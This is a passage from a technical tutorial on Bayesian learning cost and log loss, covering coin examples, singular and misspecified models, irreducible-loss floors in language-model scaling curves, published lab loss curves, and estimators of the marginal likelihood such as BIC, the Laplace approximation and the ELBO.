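$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q_n)=\frac d2\ln\frac n{2\pi e}+\frac12\ln\det I(\theta)-\ln w(\theta)+o(1)$$

where o(1) stands for an error that vanishes as n grows. Its parts have the following meanings:

- **The number of parameters, d.** Each tenfold increase in the data adds 1.15 nats per parameter.
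- **The Fisher information, I(θ).** This matrix measures how sharply the log likelihood curves around θ, on average per observation. Its entries are the expected second derivatives of −ln p(x|θ). For a coin, the second derivative is 1/θ² after a head and 1/(1 − θ)² after a tail, which averages to 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). At θ = 0.7 that is 4.76. Higher information means that the forecaster has to locate the parameter more precisely.
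- **The prior density at the true value, w(θ).** *Horseshoe Priors and MDP* (2026) calls −ln w(θ) the self-information of the true parameter. A uniform prior over a range ten times as wide adds 2.3 nats, however much data arrive, and this affects the choice between models.
- **The constant 2πe.** The 2π comes from the area under a normal curve, as it did in the Occam factor. The e appears because the comparison is with the true parameter. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, give the corresponding result for a comparison with the best fit in hindsight, which has n/2π in place of n/2πe. The difference is half a nat per parameter, because the best fit beats the true value by about that much on the data used to fit it.

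The Fisher information and the prior density both depend on the units of the parameter, but the excess loss from learning the parameter doesn't. If we express the coin's bias in percent, the information term falls by 4.605 nats and the prior term rises by the same amount.

For the coin, we can check the formula against the exact excess loss from learning the parameter. With a uniform prior, the model gives every number of heads from 0 to n probability 1/(n + 1). Given the number of heads, all orders are equally likely under both the model and the true distribution. The excess loss is therefore ln(n + 1) minus the entropy of the number of heads under the true distribution.

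| Tosses of the 0.7 coin | Unknown bias, exact excess | Unknown bias, Clarke and Barron's formula | Fair coin, excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.619 | 0.513 | 0.823 |
| 100 | 1.675 | 1.664 | 8.228 |
| 1,000 | 2.816 | 2.815 | 82.283 |

The formula is about a sixth too low at 10 tosses and almost exact at 100. The two models have the same expected loss on the first toss, and the unknown-bias model is expected to be ahead from the third toss on. By 100 tosses its expected lead is 6.55 nats, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 700.

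The fair coin scored better on the ten observed tosses, but Clarke and Barron's result is about averages, and a single short sequence can easily reverse an expected lead of 0.2 nats.

According to *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026), a result also holds for individual sequences: for almost every value of the true parameter, with probability 1, no rival forecaster can build up an unlimited lead over the Bayesian mixture. Exceptions are possible at values to which the prior gives no probability. For example, a rival who always forecasts 0.7 gains an unlimited lead if the bias is exactly 0.7, but a uniform prior gives that single value probability zero.

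#### Conditions

The formula assumes independent observations, a prior density that is continuous and positive at the true value, and a likelihood that is smooth there. The Fisher information matrix must be invertible, so that a small change to the parameters in any direction changes the forecasts. The true value must also lie inside the parameter range, not on its edge.

A coin that always lands heads does not meet the last condition. The number of heads then has zero entropy, so the unknown-bias model's excess loss from learning the bias is ln(n + 1), which grows twice as fast as the formula gives. After 100 tosses this loss is 4.62 nats, and Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, reduces it to 2.88 nats.

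The density of Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of det I(θ), so away from the edges of the parameter space the information and prior terms cancel apart from a constant. For the coin the constant is ln π, and the excess loss at 100 tosses is about 2.03 nats for any bias not too close to 0 or 1. The uniform prior gives a smaller excess loss at biases of 0.5 and 0.7 but a larger one for heavily biased coins. Takeuchi and Barron show that even Jeffreys' prior does worse than necessary when the best fit lies near an edge, and they fix this by putting slightly more prior weight there.

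### Averaging the learning cost over the prior

The learning cost depends on the true parameter, which nobody knows in advance. Its average over the prior turns out to be a familiar quantity from information theory, the mutual information between the parameter and the data. Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, give a short derivation:

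$$\int w(\theta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta^n\|Q_n)\,d\theta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{Q_n(x)}\Big]=I(\theta;x)$$

The expectation is over parameters drawn from the prior and data drawn from the model with those parameters. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm is the posterior density divided by the prior density. The mutual information is therefore also the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how much we expect to learn about the parameter from the data. So the average excess loss from having to learn the parameter equals the average amount learned about it.

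Ann, who believed the unknown-bias model, expected to lose 5.854 nats on ten tosses. The entropy of a toss, averaged over a uniform prior on the bias, is exactly half a nat, so 5 nats of her expected loss are entropy. The other 0.854 nats are the excess loss from having to learn the bias. A parameter adds no excess loss if the data carry no information about it, which is why the left-handed bias in the earlier example didn't change the marginal likelihood.

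Haussler and Opper also prove that no other forecasting strategy has a lower average excess loss. Using a different distribution R over whole sequences raises the average excess loss by KL(Q_n‖R), which can't be negative. Their argument extends from the average to the worst case. The lowest worst-case excess loss a forecaster can guarantee equals the largest mutual information that any prior can produce. Information theorists call this number the channel capacity, since we can think of the parameter as a message and the data as a noisy signal that carries it.

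### Dependent data

Most data that arrive in sequence aren't independent. Lattimore and Hutter extend Clarke and Barron's result to sources whose observations depend on earlier ones and whose behaviour changes over time. They show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q_n)\le\ln\frac1{w(\theta)}+\frac d2\ln\frac n{2\pi}+\frac12\ln\det\bar J_n(\theta)+o(1)$$

where J̄ₙ is the Fisher information per observation, averaged over the sequence. This is only an upper limit, and it is half a nat per parameter looser than Clarke and Barron's formula because it lacks the e.

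The earlier coin repeats its previous result with probability 0.9. We can model it with two unknown biases, one for tosses that follow a head and one for tosses that follow a tail, each with a uniform prior. For 100 tosses, the bound on this model's excess loss is about 4.5 nats, while the fair-coin model's excess loss is about 36 nats, so adding the two parameters greatly reduces the loss. The bound also applies to linear regression with any sequence of inputs, because the model predicts only the outcomes, not the inputs.

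However, the sensitivity of the forecasts to the parameter must not grow without limit. Lattimore and Hutter give a counterexample in which the probability of heads on toss n is θ + aₙ(θ − ½)², capped at 1, and aₙ grows very quickly. The coin is fair at θ = ½, but at any other θ the later tosses are practically certain to be heads. The range of parameters that behave like a fair coin shrinks much faster than 1/√n, so the excess loss from learning the parameter exceeds ½ ln n by an amount that grows without limit.

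### When d/2 is the wrong coefficient

Many models contain parameters that don't have separate effects. Suppose a coin has bias (1 + ab)/2, where a and b each have a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The data depend only on the product ab, so many pairs give the same bias. The coin is fair whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these pairs form a cross. At the center, where a = b = 0, the Fisher information is zero in every direction and Clarke and Barron's formula breaks down.

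Statisticians call such models singular. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews two decades of work on them and gives the learning cost as

$$\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+\text{a term that stays bounded}$$

Here λ is the real log canonical threshold and m is its multiplicity. They describe how much prior probability lies close to the nearest distribution. The prior probability of all parameters whose KL divergence exceeds the minimum by less than a small ε is proportional to

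$$\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\ln\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

With n observations, the data can't reliably distinguish parameters whose divergences differ by less than about 1/n. Setting ε = 1/n in the volume and taking minus its logarithm gives Watanabe's two growing terms. In a regular model, which satisfies the earlier conditions, the region is roughly a ball of radius √ε in d dimensions. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1.

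For the product coin, when the true coin is fair, λ is ½ rather than d/2 = 1, and m is 2. After 100 tosses, learning the parameters adds about 0.6 nats of loss, compared with 1.6 for a uniform prior on the bias itself. The two-parameter model loses less than the one-parameter model because products of two random numbers tend to be small, so its prior favours nearly fair coins. λ therefore depends on the prior as well as on the shape of the model.

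Lattimore and Hutter find the same effect when the Fisher information vanishes at a single point. If the KL divergence grows like the k-th power of the distance from the true value, the coefficient of ln n is at most d/k. For example, suppose a coin's bias is (1 + u³)/2 and u has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If the coin is fair, then k = 6 and the learning cost grows like one sixth of ln n.

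According to Watanabe, neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models and matrix factorizations are singular. In Bayesian forecasting, the singularities lower the log loss if the prior is positive there. Jeffreys' prior is zero at singularities, and under it λ is at least d/2. In general λ also depends on the unknown true distribution, so we can't calculate it from the model alone. BIC, a common approximation to the log marginal likelihood, uses the penalty (d/2) ln n for every model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) points out that BIC fails in general for singular models.

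Watanabe's result describes the limit as n grows and does not give the error at a particular sample size. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a finite-sample version of the theory. The expansion can fail for models that are both singular and misspecified.

### A model without the true value

Now suppose the model allows only the biases 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with equal prior weights, and the true bias is still 0.7. The nearest value is 0.6, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.0216 nats per toss. The total excess loss from learning the bias can't exceed ln 3, or 1.099 nats.

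| Tosses | Wrong-model cost | Learning cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2.16 | 1.09 | 3.25 |
| 1,000 | 21.60 | 1.10 | 22.70 |

More data show which of the three biases is best, but they do not remove the excess loss of 0.0216 nats per toss. The unknown-bias model's total excess loss over 1,000 tosses is only 2.8 nats.

A small sample can hide this. On the ten observed tosses, the three-bias model has a loss of 6.868 nats, lower than both the fair coin (6.931) and the unknown-bias model (7.185), even though only the unknown-bias model contains a bias of 0.7.

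### Mixtures that beat their best member

If the true distribution is one of a model's members, no forecast can have a lower expected loss than that member. If the model is misspecified, a mixture of its members can have a lower expected loss than any of them, because averaging can produce forecasts that no single member makes.

If a coin is fair but the model allows only heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, with equal prior weights, each value has an expected excess loss of 0.0204 nats per toss, or 2.04 over 100 tosses. The mixture's first forecast is 0.5, which is correct. Later, the posterior favours whichever value has fitted better so far, which moves the forecast away from 0.5, but it stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Over 100 tosses, the mixture's expected excess loss is 0.96 nats, so the part due to learning is 0.96 − 2.04 = −1.08 nats.

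This advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses. At 10,000 tosses it is about 15.5 nats, compared with an excess loss of 204 nats for either bias alone. It is small per toss because the posterior usually ends up nearly certain of one bias, and from then on the mixture forecasts almost as badly as that bias does. Like any mixture, it can't beat the member that fits the actual tosses best.

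A normal model with the wrong variance shows the same thing with a single nearest value. Suppose the measurements have variance 4, but the model assumes a variance of 1 and puts a normal prior with variance 1 on the mean, centred on the true mean. The nearest member has the right mean and an excess loss of 0.807 nats per measurement. The exact formula for the normal mean gives the learning cost as

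$$\tfrac12\ln(1+n)-2+\frac{2}{n+1}$$

which is −0.62 nats at ten measurements. Uncertainty about the mean widens the forecasts, which partly makes up for the variance being too small. By 100 measurements the posterior is narrow and the learning cost is positive, at 0.33.

### When the posterior never settles on the best member

In the three-bias example, the posterior converges to the nearest value. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that such convergence doesn't always happen, even when the model is a countable list and its best member has substantial prior weight.

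They consider predicting labels of 0 or 1 with an infinite list of classifiers, rules that each give a definite answer. To get probabilities, they give each classifier an unknown error rate and assume that its errors are equally likely on every example. They asked three Bayesian statisticians how to handle the problem, and all three proposed this conversion.

In one version of the construction, the good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, at random. The others are always right on easy examples and guess on hard ones, so if 70% of examples are hard, each of the others is wrong 35% of the time. But there are infinitely many of them, so after m examples one of roughly the first 2^(0.7m) has, by luck, guessed every hard example correctly. The prior falls off slowly along the list, so this classifier's prior weight is about 2^(−0.7m).

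Up to smaller terms, the lucky classifier loses 0.7m bits through its prior weight and almost nothing through its predictions, which have all been correct. The good classifier loses 0.722m bits through its errors, because the entropy of a 20% error rate is 0.722 bits. With enough data the posterior therefore strongly favours the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of new examples. As more examples arrive, it makes errors and another lucky classifier from further down the list replaces it, and this continues indefinitely.

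This doesn't contradict the prior-weight bound. The mixture's total log loss can exceed the good classifier's by at most a constant, and here it is lower, at about 0.7 bits per example instead of 0.722. But the posterior puts its weight on the wrong classifiers, so picking the most probable one gives bad predictions. Across their constructions, Grünwald and Langford find that when the best error rate is 20%, the most probable classifier's can be almost 36% and the full Bayesian average's can be almost 26%.

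The prior-weight bound still limits how often a Bayesian can be wrong. Whenever a Bayesian predicts the wrong label, they have given the right one a probability of at most one half, and so lose at least one bit. In the long run, the share of wrong predictions therefore can't exceed the good classifier's log loss in bits, which is 0.722 here.

Grünwald and Langford accept that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem in practice, but they show that the posterior still fails to converge when the KL divergence of the nearest member of the list is made arbitrarily small but not zero. If the list contained the true distribution, a 1949 theorem of Doob's would guarantee that the posterior converges to it. Convergence to the nearest member is normal for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, and some results point to convergence for models that already contain every mixture of their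 members.

Adding all the mixtures to the model may not help, as another of their examples shows. Each of three classifiers outputs one bit of the input as its label. On each example, one of them, chosen at random, is right, and the other two both give the same random guess. Each classifier is wrong a third of the time, and the best forecast based on any one of them has an expected loss of 0.918 bits. An equal mixture of the three gives the right label a probability of 1 when they all agree, which happens half the time, and 1/3 when they don't. Its expected loss is 0.792 bits, so a posterior over the enlarged model would move towards this mixture. But whenever the classifiers disagree, the odd one out is right and the mixture gives the other two's label a probability of 2/3, so it predicts the wrong label on half of all examples.

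## Judging how much of a measured loss is irreducible

In the examples so far we chose the true distribution, so we could calculate the entropy and subtract it from the expected loss. With real data we see only the total loss. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses 0.693 nats per toss on a fair coin, on the 0.7 coin and on a coin that always lands heads, even though the coins' entropies are 0.693, 0.611 and 0.

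The size of the floor matters when deciding whether a better model is worth building. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a task needs a loss below the floor, scaling cannot achieve it, and recommends redefining the task to remove its subjective part.

### Bounds and differences

KL divergence is never negative, so the expected loss of any model is an upper bound on the entropy. The lowest expected loss of any model so far gives the tightest bound. For discrete data the entropy can't be negative either, so the irreducible loss lies between zero and that bound.

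When two models A and B forecast the same data, the entropy cancels from the difference between their expected losses, as we saw earlier. The worse model's excess loss is at least as large as this difference. If A's expected loss is 0.9 nats per observation and B's is 0.7, at least 0.2 nats of A's loss is excess. We can't tell from these two numbers how much of the remaining 0.7 nats is excess.

A finite test set gives only an estimate of the difference, so it needs a standard error. For each observation, subtract B's loss from A's to get dᵢ. The estimate is the average of the dᵢ, and its standard error is

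$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where s_d is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. Suppose two forecasters commit to 0.6 and 0.7 before 1,000 new tosses, and 700 come up heads. On each head the first loses 0.154 nats more than the second, and on each tail 0.288 less. The average difference is 0.0216 nats with a standard error of 0.0064, so 0.7 is ahead by more than three standard errors. If we had worked out a standard error for each forecaster's loss separately and combined them as if they were independent, we would have got 0.0136 and concluded that the difference might be noise. Both forecasters lose more on the same tosses, and subtracting first removes most of that shared variation.

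The formula assumes independent observations, but words in the same document are not independent. If a test set has 100 files of 1,000 words each, and the differences for words in the same file have a correlation of only 0.05, the formula gives a standard error about seven times too small. Averaging the differences within each file and treating the 100 averages as the observations corrects for this.

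### Sources we can simulate or measure twice

We can know the floor exactly if we generate the data ourselves. Applying that floor to real data assumes that the real source behaves like our simulator, which is usually in doubt. Simulation is more useful for checking the other methods, because we can see whether they recover the known floor.

Another way to estimate the irreducible loss is to observe the same case many times. If 100 doctors read the same scan, the spread of their answers gives an estimate of the entropy of a doctor's answer given that scan. This assumes that the doctors answer independently and that nothing relevant changes between readings. It also takes many repeats, because the estimate is too low on average when there are few. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, so the average estimate from two tosses is 0.347 nats, half the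 true value of 0.693. From ten tosses the average is about 0.640. When the estimate is too low, the model looks worse than it is, because too much of its loss appears reducible.

Long passages of text almost never recur, so the entropy of language can be estimated from repeated contexts only when those contexts are short. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) estimated the entropy of English words given a few preceding words, using two standard text collections. The best models of the time had a log loss of about 4.55 bits per word, at least 0.89 bits above the estimated entropy. The real gap could have been larger, because knowing more of the preceding text can only lower the entropy on average.

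### Guessing English

In 1951 Shannon bounded the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a text. Suppose someone keeps guessing until they are right, and we write down only how many guesses each character took. A second person who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the text from those numbers, so the numbers have at least as much entropy as the text. If the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%, the entropy of English is at most 0.92 bits per character. Worse guessers give a looser bound. According to Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, asking people to bet instead of guess gives tighter bounds.

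Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off once the reader had seen about 100 characters. Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fitted a continuing decline, proportional to one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued, the entropy per character would approach zero for very long texts.

Scheibner and colleagues repeated the game with four small language models in place of people. On web pages, the models' average loss was still falling slowly after 10,000 characters of context. The loss fell similarly on Wikipedia articles, but on poems it was higher and seemed to level off. The irreducible loss for a text therefore depends on how much of it the forecaster has already seen.

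For three of the four models, the average entropy of the model's own forecasts closely matched its actual loss on long contexts. This doesn't establish that the models had reached the entropy of English, because, as Scheibner and colleagues note, there are other explanations for the match. For example, a forecaster who always says 0.5 expects to lose 0.693 nats per toss and loses exactly that on our 0.7 coin, whose entropy is 0.611.

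### Learning curves with a constant term

Researchers who train language models usually estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a formula such as

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^a}+\frac{B}{D^b}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. This is the Chinchilla formula, named after a 2022 language model. As N and D grow, both fractions shrink to zero and leave E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows the original paper in reading E as the entropy of natural text.

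That reading assumes that an infinitely large model could match the data distribution exactly, as *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) states. Suppose we use the unknown-bias model to forecast the earlier coin, which repeats its last result with probability 0.9. As the tosses accumulate, the model's loss settles at 0.693 nats per toss, and a perfectly fitted learning curve would have E = 0.693. The coin's entropy is only 0.325 nats per toss, so more than half of E is excess loss that arises because the model ignores the previous toss. In general, the curve levels off at the entropy plus the KL divergence from the data distribution to the best forecast that this kind of model can reach.

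The answer also depends heavily on the formula. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion training tokens. They fitted the losses in two ways:

| Formula | Average error on the 117 runs | Loss predicted for a larger run (actual 0.2538) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.03% | 0.2623 | 0.2193 |
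| Farseer | 0.82% | 0.2535 | 0 |

The Farseer formula lets the benefit of more data vary with the size of the model. It fits slightly better than Chinchilla's and predicts the larger run much better, but that doesn't establish a floor of zero. The formula reaches zero only at an infinite number of parameters, far outside the range of the experiments. The two formulas also disagree at much smaller sizes. With unlimited data, Farseer gives a model of 3.8 billion parameters a loss of about 0.18, which is below Chinchilla's floor.

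Leaving the constant out is no safer. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six models from the Pythia series with and without a constant. The exponent, which determines how fast the loss falls as models grow, changed by nearly a factor of two, and the fit without the constant had almost ten times the squared error. Another method is to subtract an assumed floor and fit a straight line to the rest on logarithmic axes, but this requires a very accurate floor, which researchers often don't have until they have fitted the whole curve.

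A sensible approach is to report the irreducible loss as a range. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for its test text and uses the lowest loss of any reference model, 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base, as the upper end. This range implies that between 0 and 7% of Kimi-K2-Base's loss is excess.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Companies rarely publish the losses of their most advanced models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing AI developers' models by perplexity, whose logarithm, log-perplexity, is the average log loss per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the calculation uses the natural logarithm, so the published values are in nats per token.

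OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate losses of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent unnamed model. These are trained models' held-out losses, not marginal likelihoods, which would also include the loss on all the training text, starting from forecasts based on the prior alone.

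Since every model was evaluated on the same code, the entropy cancels when their losses are subtracted. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that KL divergence fell by about 0.15 nats per token, so at least 16% of GPT-4's loss was excess. The share of the excess that has been eliminated depends on the entropy floor, and the floors in this table are all hypothetical.

| Floor | GPT-4's excess loss | Recent model's excess loss | Share of excess removed |
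|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% |

The measurements are consistent with a floor of either 0.6 or 0.3. OpenAI has removed about half of the excess loss since GPT-4 if the floor is 0.6, but about a quarter if it is 0.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the AI evaluation group METR, fits two connected straight lines to log-perplexity against release date, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The floor doesn't affect this comparison, because subtracting the same floor from every loss leaves the slopes unchanged, but it does limit how long the faster decline can continue. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach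 zero in under five years and a floor of 0.6 in about one. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the difficulties.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts the measurements partly because the held-out set is small, which OpenAI acknowledges. In the earlier example of 100 files of 1,000 words, with words treated as tokens, a standard deviation of 1 nat in the differences between two models would give a standard error of about 0.023. A fall of 0.15 would stand out, but a year's progress at the earlier rate would be about one standard error.

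Mowshowitz also doubts whether the published curve corrects for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.8 nats per token, for a total of 200 nats. Another tokenizer splits the same file into 320 tokens and a second model has an average loss of 0.7 nats per token, for a total of 224 nats. The second model has the lower loss per token but assigns the file a lower probability.

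*The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens, which gives 0.8 and 0.896 here. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, from the documentation for a set of language models, describes software that assigns each token's loss to the bytes of the original document and compares models in bits per byte.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. However, it doesn't measure the contribution of reinforcement learning, the second stage. Mowshowitz observes that in OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly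 all the progress between them came after pretraining.

We can't directly compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss values. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Because the data differ, the entropy no longer cancels, and one company's losses could be lower just because its test set is more predictable. The units differ because the tokenizers do. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. Converting to bits per byte would put the losses in the same units, but both companies would still have to score the same documents. Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could put together a shared test set fairly easily.

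Even the shapes of the curves need some care. A change of units multiplies a whole curve by about the same factor, so it wouldn't alter a sevenfold change in slope. A change of data could, because a company that trains on more code will see its KL divergence on code fall faster than on other text. It is somewhat reassuring that Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found strongly correlated losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix across the base models behind 19 published reasoning models. All 19 were models whose parameters anyone can download, so the correlation may not hold for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

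### Leaked test data

All of these inferences assume that the models haven't seen the test data. A forecaster who has already seen HHTHHTHHTH can assign probability 1 to each outcome and have zero loss, although ten tosses of the 0.7 coin have an entropy of 6.109 nats. The forecaster's loss is then no longer an upper bound on the entropy, and a lower loss no longer means a lower KL divergence.

Even a small leak of test data into training can distort a comparison of losses. Suppose a model forecasts new code exactly as well as GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, but has memorised a sixth of the test set and has almost no loss on that part. Its average loss is 0.76, the same as the recent model's, so someone comparing the averages would wrongly infer an improvement of 0.15 nats over GPT-4. A learning curve fitted to contaminated losses would also underestimate the irreducible loss.

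Using the same test set for years lets the entropy cancel when models' losses are compared, but it also gives the test data more time to leak into training data, especially as programmers copy code between projects. Luo and colleagues tested their models on a company's internal code and checked that it did not overlap with the training data. Ivanov used only text written after each model's training data ended. Later text can still contain quotes or copies of earlier text, so a date check works best together with a search for duplicates.

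## Estimating the marginal likelihood when the integral has no formula

Computing a held-out loss requires only a trained model's forecasts, but computing the marginal likelihood requires integrating over all parameter values, and for most models this integral has no formula. Statisticians therefore estimate it, and an error of one nat in the estimated log marginal likelihood changes a Bayes factor by a factor of about 2.7.

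### Why drawing from the prior fails

The simplest method is to draw parameter values from the prior and average their likelihoods, as we did at the start. It works well for the coin, where 1,000 draws give a standard error of about 0.03 nats.

For fifty coins, each with its own unknown bias and each showing HHTHHTHHTH, the exact log marginal likelihood is 50 × −7.185 = −359.27. A useful draw must contain fifty reasonable biases at once, and almost none do. *Overlap, Not Moments* (Micaletto, 2026) cites a general result that methods of this kind need about e^KL draws, where KL is the divergence of the posterior from the distribution that supplies the draws. For one coin and a uniform prior, that divergence is 0.637 nats, so a few draws are enough. For fifty coins it is 31.8 nats, so about 70 trillion draws are needed. With only a million, the estimate is more than 11 nats too low at least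 half the time.

### Why the estimated loss is too high on average

The average over prior draws is unbiased, meaning that it equals the marginal likelihood on average over many repetitions. Its logarithm is too low on average. With a single draw from the prior, the expected likelihood of the ten tosses is exactly 1/1320, but the expected log likelihood is

$$\int_0^1\big[7\ln\theta+3\ln(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta=-10$$

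So the estimated loss averages 10 nats when the true one is 7.185. The cause is the shape of the logarithm. Overestimating by half adds 0.41 nats, while underestimating by half subtracts 0.69. Jensen's inequality states this in general, with Z for the marginal likelihood and Ẑ for its estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln\hat Z]\le\ln\mathbb{E}[\hat Z]=\ln Z$$

When the errors are small, the log estimate is too low on average by about half the relative variance of Ẑ, so this bias shrinks as the number of draws grows. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) shows that the chance of the log estimate being too high by b nats or more is at most e^−b, which is less than 1% for 5 nats. There is no similar limit on how far it can fall short. Models with more parameters usually have noisier estimates, so the downward bias tends to count against them.

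### BIC

The cheapest estimate needs only the best fit, the number of parameters d and the number of observations n:

$$\ln p(D)\approx\ln p(D\mid\hat\theta)-\frac d2\ln n$$

For the coin, BIC gives −6.109 − 1.151 = −7.260, which is 0.075 nats below the exact value. BIC keeps only the terms that grow with the amount of data. The terms it drops, which appear in Clarke and Barron's expansion, approach a constant, so more data doesn't remove the error. If the coin keeps landing heads 70% of the time, BIC's underestimate approaches 0.14 nats.

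The prior is one of the terms BIC drops. If we knew in advance that the bias was between 0.6 and 0.8, and spread the prior evenly over that range, the exact log marginal likelihood would rise to −6.187. BIC would still be −7.260, which is below the fair coin's −6.931, so we would wrongly favour the fair coin. We could not detect this error from the calculation, because BIC has no standard error and gives the same number every time.

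### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation extends the earlier Occam factor calculation, which fitted a normal curve to the posterior's peak θ̂, to any number of parameters:

$$\ln p(D)\approx\ln p(D\mid\hat\theta)+\ln p(\hat\theta)+\frac d2\ln 2\pi-\frac12\ln\det H$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of −ln[p(D|θ)p(θ)] at the peak. For the coin, the formula gives −7.121, as before, which is 0.064 nats too high.

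The Laplace approximation can be much worse when the posterior has several peaks. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean sin w and standard deviation 1, where w has a uniform prior between −α and α. Since the sine repeats every 2π, widening the prior adds equally high peaks. The fraction of the prior range that fits the data stays about the same, and so does the true marginal likelihood. But the Laplace estimate includes only one peak, so it falls in proportion to 1/α, as the prior density does.

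Suppose 100 readings average 0.5. Each period then has two equal peaks, at π/6 and 5π/6. With α = π there are two peaks in range, and the log estimate is about ln 2 = 0.7 nats too low. With α = 10π there are 20 peaks, and the estimate is 3.0 nats too low. With α = 100π it is 5.3 nats too low. Anyone using these estimates to choose α would wrongly conclude that the data favoured a narrow prior.

Lovick, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling*, tested the approximation on larger problems. They used it to integrate out latent variables, such as the unknown brightness corrections of individual supernovae, and handled the few remaining parameters with nested sampling, described below. When the latent variables had an exactly normal posterior, the error never exceeded 0.06 nats, even with 25,600 latent variables. The largest run took 12 minutes, and they projected that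 nested sampling over all the parameters would take 37 years.

Heavier tails produced larger errors. With a heavy-tailed prior on each object's latent variable, the Laplace estimate was 1.00 nats too low for 50 objects and 1.86 too low for 150. A correction based on the fourth derivative at the peak cut the error for 50 objects to 0.17. In a third test, the observations barely changed once a latent variable was large, so the posterior had wide flat shoulders. The Laplace estimate was −16.68, against −15.94 from full nested sampling. Five repeat runs of the Laplace method varied by only 0.04 nats, far less than the error. The fourth-derivative correction couldn't help because the shoulders were far from the peak.

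Lovick and colleagues found a check that exposed the problem. They drew latent variables from the fitted normal curve, weighted each draw by the ratio of the true posterior density to the fitted density, and calculated how many equally weighted draws the set was equivalent to. This was nearly the full number of draws when the approximation held, but less than 1% of it when the approximation failed.

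### The variational lower bound

Variational inference picks the closest match to the posterior from a convenient family of distributions, such as normal distributions. It also gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. To derive it, start from Bayes' rule, p(D) = p(D|θ)p(θ)/p(θ|D), which holds at every θ. Take logarithms, average over any distribution q(θ), and add and subtract ln q(θ):

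$$\begin{aligned}
\ln p(D)&=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid D)}\right]\\
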